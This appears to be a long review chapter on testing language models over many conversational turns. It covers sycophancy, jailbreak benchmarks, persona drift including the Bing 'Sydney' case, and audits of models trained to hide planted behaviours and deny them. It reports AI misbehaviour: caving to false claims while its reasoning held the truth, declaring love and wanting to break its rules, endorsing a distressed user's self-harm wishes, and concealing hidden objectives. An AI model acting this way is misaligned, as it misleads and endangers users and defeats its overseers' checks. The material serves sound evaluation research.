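Over the same five turns, the adaptive interrogator got the model to abandon the correct answer two and a half times as often as the scripts did. The weaker interrogator model did almost as well over five turns but was 17 points behind by turn 25, perhaps because it ran out of good arguments. All of these versions apply pressure, so they can't show how much a model's position would weaken over 25 friendly turns, which is a matter of persona drift.

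Random word choice explains little of the result. Tang and colleagues varied the randomness setting for DeepSeek's replies from none to full, and the collapse rate by turn 25 stayed between 91 and 93 per cent.

The models often gave way while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. For the four targets that reveal some of this reasoning, the right answer appeared there in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question. In the session about traffic lights, DeepSeek agreed on turn 12 that they weigh cars. In its reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. A wrong answer late in such a session is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the correct information.

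### When the model answers before the pressure arrives

Pressure can change a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and diagrams from maths problems, and had the user assert a wrong answer. When the researchers restored a model's original, unpressured reasoning and let it answer again, 79 per cent of its sycophantic answers to the maths problems reverted to the correct one.

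Islam and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn pressure, but their multi-turn sessions have only two turns. In the single-turn version, the user gives a wrong answer in the same message as the question. In the multi-turn version, the model answers first and then the user objects. The user pushes once in both versions, so the difference is whether the model has already committed to an answer.

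Two of the five models seemed to do better when they had answered first. The share of cases with sycophantic reasoning fell from 37 to 11 per cent for Grok 4.2 Reasoning, and from 61 to 57 per cent for Mistral Small 4, though the second drop is small enough to be due to chance. The other three models did worse with two turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, adopted the user's wrong answer in 40 per cent of single-turn cases and 51 per cent of two-turn cases.

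An earlier correct answer therefore makes some models less likely to give way, but not others. We can't use the experiment to predict what happens on the tenth challenge, but it shows that a multi-turn test isn't necessarily harder than a single-turn one. Before comparing two such tests, a tester has to check when the pressure comes in the conversation.

### Warmth and realism

Emotional appeals seemed to work best in SPINE. The judge lowered its score after 44 per cent of them, compared with 20 to 26 per cent of the other kinds of argument. When the user claimed to feel hurt over a false assumption, the score dropped 80 per cent of the time.

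Some of those drops in score may only reflect a politer tone. A reply scores 4 if it explicitly rejects the false claim, and 3 if it is polite and keeps the facts right without conceding anything of substance. A model that softens its tone for a hurt user would therefore lose a point without getting anything wrong. The collapse rate avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the model asserts the falsehood.

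Pulipaka and colleagues argue that many tests count kindness as yielding in this way, and that developers who train models to pass them will end up with cold models. If someone says their friends have just humiliated them for believing that the earth is flat, a good reply says that the earth is round and also acknowledges the humiliation. They also object that SPINE's sessions are nearly continuous cross-examination and lack the variety of real conversation.

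Their own benchmark, FIGS, gives a simulated user a biography, a writing style and a plan for five messages, which they count as ten turns because they include the model's replies. In one kind of scenario, the user might want help with a complaint about a colleague. The user adapts to the model's replies and may ask again, cite experience or push back gently. A judge model then scores yielding and warmth separately.

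With no special instructions, the eight models yielded in 26 to 64 per cent of the 390 scenarios that test for it. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in SPINE, yielded in 27 per cent. Models therefore still give way without cross-examination, although these rates are probably higher than ordinary conversation would produce, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one.

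The researchers found that 94 per cent of the failures came after the first reply, and they cite this as a reason to test over several turns. Much of that figure is due to the test's design. Four of the five replies come after the first, so 80 per cent of failures would fall there even if they were spread evenly, and the user usually can't push back until the model has answered.

An instruction to put accuracy first lowered the rate of yielding for all eight models, by 24 to 57 percentage points, but also made them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's yielding fell from 64 to 7 per cent of scenarios, while its failures of warmth, measured on another 110 scenarios, rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. A longer instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced its yielding to 25 per cent with almost no loss of warmth, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules.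 The rate of yielding therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a tester needs to report both.

### Telling a justified change of mind from surrender

Giving way is a fault only if nothing in the conversation justified it. Under FIGS's rules, a model should keep a supported position when the user insists, expresses distress or appeals to status, but change it when the user supplies relevant new facts or reasoning.

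Suppose the colleague in the complaint missed a deadline, and the model says that this doesn't prove bad intent. The user answers, "I need you to take my side." If the model now calls the delay deliberate, it has given way to pressure. But if the user instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage, the model should change its view. This distinction goes back to 1955, when the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated agreeing in order to be accepted from agreeing because another person's statement is evidence.

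Counting changed answers can misjudge whether a model gave way to pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues took 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid evidence partway through, and applied SYCON-Bench's counting rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's replies. The rule recorded a change of side in 25 conversations, but the FIGS judge found nothing wrong in 14 of them. In nine others, the model accommodated the user without changing sides, so the rule recorded nothing. These figures don't give an error rate for SYCON-Bench's published results, because the users in its own conversations never offer a valid reason to change.

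Graders can make mistakes even when they check answers against a key. In SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, a user disputes the model's answer in mathematics or medicine, and any change in correctness counts as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test with 400 questions. With GPT-4o as the grader, they found 93 changes after the strongest rebuttal; with Gemini 3.8 Flash, they found 40 in the same replies. Their own judge did not count 20 of those 40 as sycophancy, so they read these 20 themselves. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the other eleven, it had kept a right answer that the grader marked wrong because of its phrasing or format.

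SPINE avoids the difficulty by having the user defend only false claims, so no change of mind is ever justified. But a model that never changed its mind about anything would get a perfect score. One target, the base version of the open model Olmo 3 7B, came close to this. It lacks the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and it often repeated the same reply. It collapsed in only 8 per cent of the sessions on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to engage and leave the model out of their later analysis.

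A tester can check for stubbornness by running matched sessions in which the user is right. Suppose the booking assistant says that a hotel has no pool. In half the sessions, the customer only insists that it has one. In the other half, the customer also forwards the hotel's announcement of its new pool. A sound assistant changes its answer only in the sessions with the announcement. The tester should decide and write down what evidence would justify a change before running the sessions, because almost any argument looks persuasive once the model has accepted it.

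The replay test helps separate the effect of the customer's arguments from the effect of repeating them. The tester puts all the arguments into one message in a new session. If the assistant changes its answer there too, the arguments were enough without the repetition. Stubbornness may currently be rarer than giving way to pressure, since none of the eight models in FIGS broke the rule about accepting good evidence.

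### Dropping a refusal

In tests of refusals, exposure occurs on the first turn where a judge finds that the model has produced something it should have declined. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model do this. The results look much like those for sycophancy, but the comparisons between short and long sessions have more serious problems.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 scripted jailbreak conversations of two to six turns. In its tests, these succeeded more often than single messages with the same aims, and the gap widened with more turns. In the categories where single messages succeeded least often, the success rate of six-turn conversations was up to 44.8 per cent higher.

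That figure doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. A different program wrote the single messages, and the longer conversations were selected because they had worked against a panel of models. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores exaggerates the gap further, because unusually low scores are partly due to chance.

Extra attempts alone produced similar gains. When Song and colleagues ran each scripted conversation up to ten times instead of once, without making it longer, the share that succeeded against one small DeepSeek model rose from 27 to 78 per cent. Those rates are based on one judge model's scores; with another judge, the success rate for a single attempt was 83 per cent.

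In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how good a technique is from how much searching it does. They ran five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests, first with the limits set by each method's inventors, up to 50 exchanges with the target model, and then with a limit of 10 exchanges and no restarts. They also compared each method's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, with the methods labelled A to E.

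| Method | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| B | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| C | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| D | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| E | 57% | 32% | 25% |

Method B looked the strongest and A the weakest, but A did better than B under equal conditions. Much of B's apparent strength came from searching for longer, and nearly all of D's came from a lenient judge. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly ran one method that followed a new plan each time and another that reran a single plan with random variation. Their success rates ended up about the same, so long interrogations may owe much of their apparent skill to persistence.

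MT-JailBench doesn't compare one message with many, so it doesn't show how length itself affects the results. Google DeepMind has still come closest to making that comparison, and it found that a second message made harmful text less likely.

A conversation long enough for one kind of test may be far too short for another. For refusals, the share of conversations in which models have given way can level off early. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), it was 6 per cent by turn 1, 22 per cent by turn 2, 26 per cent by turn 3 and only about two points more by turn 5. The persuasion had almost no effect on the topic the models refused most firmly, partly because some of the questioning models wouldn't raise it. SPINE's curves for stereotypes, by contrast, kept rising after turn 5, by 6 to 16 points by turn 10.

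Researchers reported in October 2026 that successful sessions still worked after they removed about half of the earlier queries, although the questioner may have needed those queries to find the later ones.

Single-turn tests take less effort than longer ones, but one study suggests they are an imperfect substitute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations involving risks to teenagers. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The model ranked first on single messages came third in conversation, the one ranked sixth came first, and the one ranked third came eighth.

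The two tests used different scenarios, so some of these changes in ranking may be unrelated to conversation length. Wang and colleagues also warn against attributing the difference in average scores to the extra turns. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. A single-turn ranking is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but not to choose between two with similar scores.

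## Measuring changes of character over a long conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a small group of testers. The technology columnist Kevin Roose questioned it for two hours. He wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) that the cheerful search assistant seemed to turn into a second character, which called itself Sydney, said it wanted to break its rules and urged him to leave his wife.

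The transcript shows when the change began. On the seventh turn, Roose asked the chatbot whether it wished it could change any of its rules, and it said no. On the fifteenth, he introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide, and it replied that it didn't know whether it had one. On the sixteenth, he asked it to tap into that self and be "as unfiltered as possible". It warned him that this was "not the real me", then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to break them. After about an hour, without a similar request, it declared its love for him. It kept returning to the subject for much of the next hour, but still gave ordinary shopping advice when he asked for help buying a rake.

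Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, published soon afterward, reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. The post explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the questions. A second post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, with the history cleared after each session. Under the five-turn limit, Roose's session would have ended before he asked about changing the rules.

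Roose wrote that the conversation had revealed "a kind of split personality", but also that his questions might have made unhinged replies more likely.

Other users' experiences give the first reading some support. Mollman's *Fortune* article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted in November 2022 about an earlier Microsoft chatbot, also named Sydney. According to the complaint, the chatbot became rude after the user compared it to another robot, and wrote "You are irrelevant and doomed" when the user warned that they might report it. *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes similar hostility in an argument about whether an Avatar film had come out yet. Neither user seems to have asked about hidden desires, so Bing could turn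 hostile without questions like Roose's.

But both of those users were arguing with the chatbot, and it may have copied their tone. In Roose's session, Bing expressed the wish to break its rules only after he had asked for something like it. The declaration of love is harder to attribute to his questions, but it came after an hour of intimate conversation. People published these sessions because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often Bing behaved this way. The limit on turns doesn't help decide between the readings, because it would have kept the behavior from appearing whether the character was hidden or induced.

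### Three ways to measure drift

*Persona drift* is a gradual change from the character a model had at the start of a session. To measure it, a tester needs to observe the model in the same way at several points in the conversation without changing what comes next.

One method is to repeat a questionnaire. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. After themes 12, 24 and 36, the researchers saved the conversation and gave the model 14 psychological questionnaires. They tested nine models, with 20 conversations each.

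Larger models tended to drift more. Of 40 scales covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, the smallest Llama 3.1 model changed significantly on 17 and the largest on 33. The small models often declined to discuss personal matters on the grounds that they were AIs, whereas the larger ones invented memories and feelings, so the small models were not necessarily better at keeping a character. Choi and colleagues suggest that the invented details then influenced later answers.

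Side questions are a shorter version of the same idea. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Marta, the booking assistant's persona, is still in character on turn 20. The tester copies the session, asks the copy how Marta feels about Lisbon, and then deletes it. The original session continues without the question, so asking it can't keep Marta in character or push her out of it.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn the answers to such questions into a number. They ask a simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before a conversation, then ask again as it goes on. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. Drift at turn t is

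drift(t) = 1 − cos(angle between the first answer and the answer at turn t),

which is 0 when the two point the same way and grows as they diverge. The measure can't tell drift from an appropriate change. A client who arrives anxious and leaves reassured should give a different answer about emotions at the end.

Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stayed in character when asked about themselves but moved away from it in free conversation. A questionnaire may therefore show a steady character even when ordinary users would see it change.

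The third method uses the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait. They can then track how far the activations extend along that direction on every turn without questioning the model, but they need access to its internals.

### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed study of this kind is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but the team studied open models from other companies: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

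They began with 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play each role, which made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same with the model's answers as its usual self. The axis is the difference between the two:

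Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles.

A high position on the axis means the model's activations resemble those of its default character. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near that end, and roles such as bard and ghost lie near the other.

Lu and colleagues checked that the axis affects behaviour by pushing the activations along it. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

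They then had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. In coding and writing, the target models drifted slightly but stayed within their normal range. In therapy and philosophy, they moved far towards the other end. The pattern was the same for all three target models, regardless of which of three models played the user.

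Length alone can't explain the drift, since 15 turns of coding had little effect. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

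That conclusion may be too strong. One message is usually enough to tell whether a conversation is about software or grief, so the prediction could work largely by identifying the subject. The latest message also depends on what came before it, because a simulated user who receives sympathetic replies may confide more. Replaying the late messages in fresh sessions would separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

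Still, one example shows that a model can move back toward its default character. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which put it far from that character on the first turn. It gradually returned to its normal range as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused one about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Roose's question about the rake had a similar but briefer effect on Bing.

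A model can move away from the assistant end without becoming dangerous. In a two-turn experiment on Qwen, researchers had the model play one of the roles, then asked it a harmful question. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The experiment also shows that a model's character can change a lot in just one turn if it is instructed to change.

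### Holding a model near its default character

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift, by a method they call *activation capping*. They set a minimum position on the axis, close to where the default assistant usually sits. Whenever the model's activations fell below it, the software added back exactly the missing amount:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, h·v is the current position and τ is the minimum. If the position is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes.

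Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. However, the harmful replies came from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply. The figure measures resistance to those prompts and doesn't show how much capping would reduce harm in long conversations.

The evidence for long conversations is a few replayed examples. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen encouraged healthier behaviour and Llama recognised the distress. Using identical messages makes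 the comparison fair, but the examples don't give a success rate because the researchers picked conversations that had gone wrong.

The study offers a way to combine the two readings of Sydney. Lu and colleagues found the same axis in versions of the models that had not yet been trained as assistants, where it separated helpful professionals from spiritual and other characters. The later training seems to move a model towards one end of the axis without removing the other characters. If Bing's model was similar, it could produce Sydney from the start, but the conversation determined whether that character appeared. That would not mean Sydney was the real character behind the assistant.

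The three models are small by current standards, none used step-by-step reasoning, and a model played every user in the 15-turn conversations. Newer commercial models may keep their default character better or worse.

### Where long conversations between models end up

A conversation that nobody steers may settle into a pattern that depends on the model. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 description of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 per cent of these conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the warmth of the other's last message, so a small bias grows with every exchange.

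Ko and Geiping looked for such end points in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies were similar to other models' at first, then moved towards a region of their own. The researchers call these regions attractors, a term for states to which a changing system tends to return. The replies still diverged when the models had no sides to defend, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers ran each one three times.

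Ko and Geiping's repeated runs are better evidence of the separation than their numerical test, which is weaker than it looks. The test divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping count any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.1. But the squared distance between two groups already includes the spread of both, so the score is above 1 even if the groups overlap completely. With equal spreads, complete overlap would give a score of 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

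When different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Similarly, when one model interrogates another over many turns, the target may adopt some of the interrogator's manner, and a tester who reads only the final replies could mistake this for a trait of the target. Repeating the sessions with a different interrogator would help detect this influence.

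### Drift from an assigned character

Early research on drift studied characters that testers assigned in an opening instruction. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the model's attention to the instructions fades. Attention is how a model weighs earlier text when it computes the next piece, and as a conversation grows, the opening instructions become a smaller share of that text.

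That model is now several generations old, but in September 2026 Leins and colleagues found substantial drift in recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. The study used 1,200 conversations, each 28 messages (14 turns) long. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a maximum total score of 54.

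Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the symptoms had nearly disappeared by the end. The researchers tried three ways of preventing this:

| Text added during the conversation | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to stay in character | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description of the character again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
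| New instruction about specific behaviours | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover two versions, one that gave reminders at fixed points and one that gave them whenever the score had moved far enough. The timing made no consistent difference, and none of the methods stopped the decline.

The 87 per cent figure needs some caution because the judges were rating the same behaviours that the specific instructions targeted. A model had used the judges' earlier ratings for each symptom to write instructions on which behaviours the student should show more or less of. This is useful for keeping a simulated student on target, but the improvement may not extend to aspects of the character that nobody was rating.

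Drift may not fully explain the fall in the untreated conversations either. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a chat about school may offer fewer chances to mention lost homework as it goes on. Without a comparison group of real students having the same conversation, it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to drift.

Some assigned characters become easier to recognise over time. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models on transcripts of American court hearings, American school board meetings and New Zealand council meetings, so that each could imitate a particular participant. They simulated whole meetings, then compared the first and last tenth of each. One program judged whether a remark could plausibly have come from the person the model was imitating, and its acceptance rate rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all six trained versions.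 On a harder test, in which a program had to pick the right speaker from everyone present, accuracy rose in three versions and fell in the other three.

Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the later parts of a meeting look more like the training examples, in which the model continues a discussion already under way. Many of the changes were small compared with their margin of error. The software kept only the last 1,024 tokens of the discussion, roughly 750 words, so the models never worked from a long history, even in long meetings. The study therefore shows that a character can persist over many turns, but it did not test whether the character would persist as the history given to the model grows.

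### Testing the proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three main causes of drift: fading attention to the opening instructions, imitation of the conversation so far, and a default character that training never fully defined. Ko and Geiping trace the last idea to a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that "the assistant" is an underspecified fictional character and that a model fills in the gaps from other text it has seen. The conversation's length and subject should affect drift differently under each explanation.

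| Proposed cause | Effect of more turns | Effect of the subject | What should reverse the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Drift grows with the amount of text | Little | Repeating the instructions |
| Imitation | Amplifies whatever is already in the history | Through the tone and content of earlier messages | Changing the history |
| Loosely defined default | Little by itself | Large, perhaps from the first turn | Returning to an ordinary task |

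Leins and colleagues' results with reminders support the first explanation. When they repeated the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the next four messages, whereas it fell by 5.2 points over stretches without a reminder. The comparison is not exact because the second figure includes the early part of the conversation, before any reminders. The effect didn't last, possibly because the model could see each reminder for only one reply.

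Fading attention to opening instructions can't account for the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because they gave the target models no such instructions. It also doesn't explain why coding and therapy conversations with the same number of turns had such different effects. In *Point of Order*, models that had a written description of a person but no special training became harder to identify in five of six versions, even though the history was always short. Those differences were uncertain, but they suggest that drift can occur without a long history.

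Luo and Laban's experiment is strong evidence for imitation. When two models talk, the software has to label the earlier messages to distinguish a model's own from the other's. Luo and Laban compared standard labels with ones rewritten from each model's point of view, without changing the messages' wording. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, human annotators found that one speaker had taken on the other's role in 82 per cent of the conversations with standard labels, and in none with the rewritten ones. Drift in the answers to side questions also fell, but by less. The new labels could not have helped so much if length had been the main problem.

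Imitation could also explain why Choi and colleagues' larger models appeared to build on a past they had invented, and why Bing, according to Microsoft, reflected the tone of the questions. It can even account for the trained meeting participants, because a history full of remarks in character gives a model good examples to continue. If imitation is the cause, a long session should stabilise a character when the early replies are in character and undermine it when they aren't.

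The third explanation best fits the difference between topics in the Assistant Axis study. Developers train assistants heavily on practical tasks, so other characters may be more likely to appear when a user asks an unusual question about the model's inner life. The third explanation also fits Qwen's return to its default when the user asked for ordinary explanations, but it can't easily explain the relabelling result. Lu and colleagues' conversations don't rule out imitation either, since a distressed user supplies more emotional text to copy than a programmer does.

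A tester could separate the effects of length and subject with three sets of sessions. In the first, the booking assistant handles forty turns of hotel enquiries. In the second, a customer asks at once whether the assistant is lonely. In the third, the customer asks the same question after forty turns about hotels. If the second and third sets give similar answers, the earlier turns made no difference, and any change of character came from the subject. If the assistant stays in character in the second set but not in the third, the length or content of the history mattered. The tester can then find out which by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length.

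## Searching for a behaviour a model was trained to hide

A tester searching for a hidden behaviour doesn't know what subject to ask about, whereas one who asks the booking assistant whether it is lonely knows what kind of answer to look for. The model also denies having any hidden behaviour. If forty turns reveal nothing, the tester can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the questions missed it.

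Researchers test interrogators by training a model to do something odd and to deny it, then giving it to an interrogator who hasn't been told what the behaviour is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often the interrogator finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

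Earlier studies offered only a handful of models trained to hide a behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56. All are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and others favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

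The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 6,000 sample conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which fictional researchers observed PRISM-4 behaving this way.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated questioner drew out confessions, and another model rewrote those replies to remove the admission. In the milder version of this training, the target model learned from the rewritten replies. In the stricter version, it also saw the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each way with each version of the training, producing 56 models.

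The *confession rate* is the share of replies in which a model explicitly acknowledges its hidden behaviour. Both kinds of training lowered it substantially, and the stricter kind lowered it more. Models that learned the behaviour from documents still confessed more often than those that learned it from conversations, perhaps because the documents gave them a description of the behaviour to repeat.

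### What the investigator agent found

An *investigator agent* is a model that questions a target model on its own and reports what the target may be hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could give the target instructions, start new sessions and continue old ones. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), then narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

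| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of automated multi-turn conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same three, with many prompts written by another model | 51.6–58.0% |

Ordinary chat often revealed the hidden behaviour even though the models rarely confessed. Training against confession changes what a model says about itself but doesn't remove the behaviour, and the researchers included 1,000 examples of the behaviour in that training to preserve it. A model that flatters everyone may deny doing so and then praise the user's question. If the booking assistant has a hidden preference for Corvina, a tester will probably learn more by requesting hotels in twenty cities than by asking twenty times whether it has a favourite chain.

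Chatting with a model reveals a hidden behaviour only if ordinary requests trigger it. Across the four models trained to withhold information that might help someone harm an animal, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. For one of the models trained to be sceptical about AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. That model showed its scepticism when a user discussed specific legislation, but the agent questioning it seldom raised the subject.

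The success rates look better than they would in practice because the agent could make up to ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as a success. The agent was told that a planted behaviour definitely existed, and was encouraged to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supported that many. If every run had produced ten guesses, with one correct guess in each successful run, about one guess in 28 would have been right with ordinary chat. A developer who received such a list would have to investigate all ten guesses.

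The benchmark also does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour. To measure them, a tester would have to give the agent some control models with no hidden behaviour and allow it to report that it had found nothing.

### Long conversations and varied prompts

The summaries in the table came from Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic that turns short scenario descriptions into multi-turn conversations with a target model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. A judge model scored the results for concerning and bizarre behaviour. The investigator agent received summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations and could also read the full transcripts.

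These conversations helped the agent identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had the summaries, compared with 17 when it had only chat. A model can show deference most clearly after a user has made a mistake and defended it, which takes more than one turn. But the agent identified concern for animals in 37 runs with the summaries, down from 60 with only chat.

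The agent with summaries could still chat with the target model, but in runs where it read the summaries, it sent about a third as many messages as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its messages to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The overall score may therefore have been lower because of the topics the agent chose, not the length of the conversations.

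One of the planted behaviours is to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, so a test that sends one message can't detect it. Petri's summaries of long conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

The most successful tools generated many varied prompts, using three alternatives to asking the target model an ordinary question. In *prefilling*, the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model finishes it. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. In *text completion*, the model continues a document with no conversation. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, these methods did not improve on ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When another model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0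 per cent.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, was especially useful for finding the conditions that trigger a behaviour. The agent rarely discovered through ordinary chat that one model praised only Anthropic researchers. With user sampling, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. If no message mentioned the user's employer, a tester could spend hundreds of turns with that model without seeing the favouritism.

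Varied prompts appear to work better than long conversations here, but the comparison doesn't use a matched budget. The agent's 25,000-token limit excluded the output of its tools, so one request could return 100 replies while using almost none of the limit. Some of the improvement must come from having more chances to see the behaviour, and some from using prompts written by a model that was told how to write them.

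Most of the improvement also came from the models that had learned from documents. On these models, text completion with many prompts succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stricter training. This may be because the tool asks a model to continue a document, and these models learned about the behaviour from documents. On the models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful.

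Sheshadri and colleagues gave every run the same token limit, so we can't tell from their results whether a longer investigation would have found more. Huang and colleagues varied the number of messages in Google DeepMind's experiments, but they told their interrogators which single behaviour to look for each time.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also gave every investigation the same limit, 15 turns. They planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models. Their investigator agent started with ten answers that displayed the bias, so it had less need to search than AuditBench's agent.

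### Teams, parallel agents and false alarms

In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. In a 2025 Anthropic game, four teams with different access to a model tried to discover its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. This objective led it, for example, to recommend bottled water too often. Three teams succeeded.

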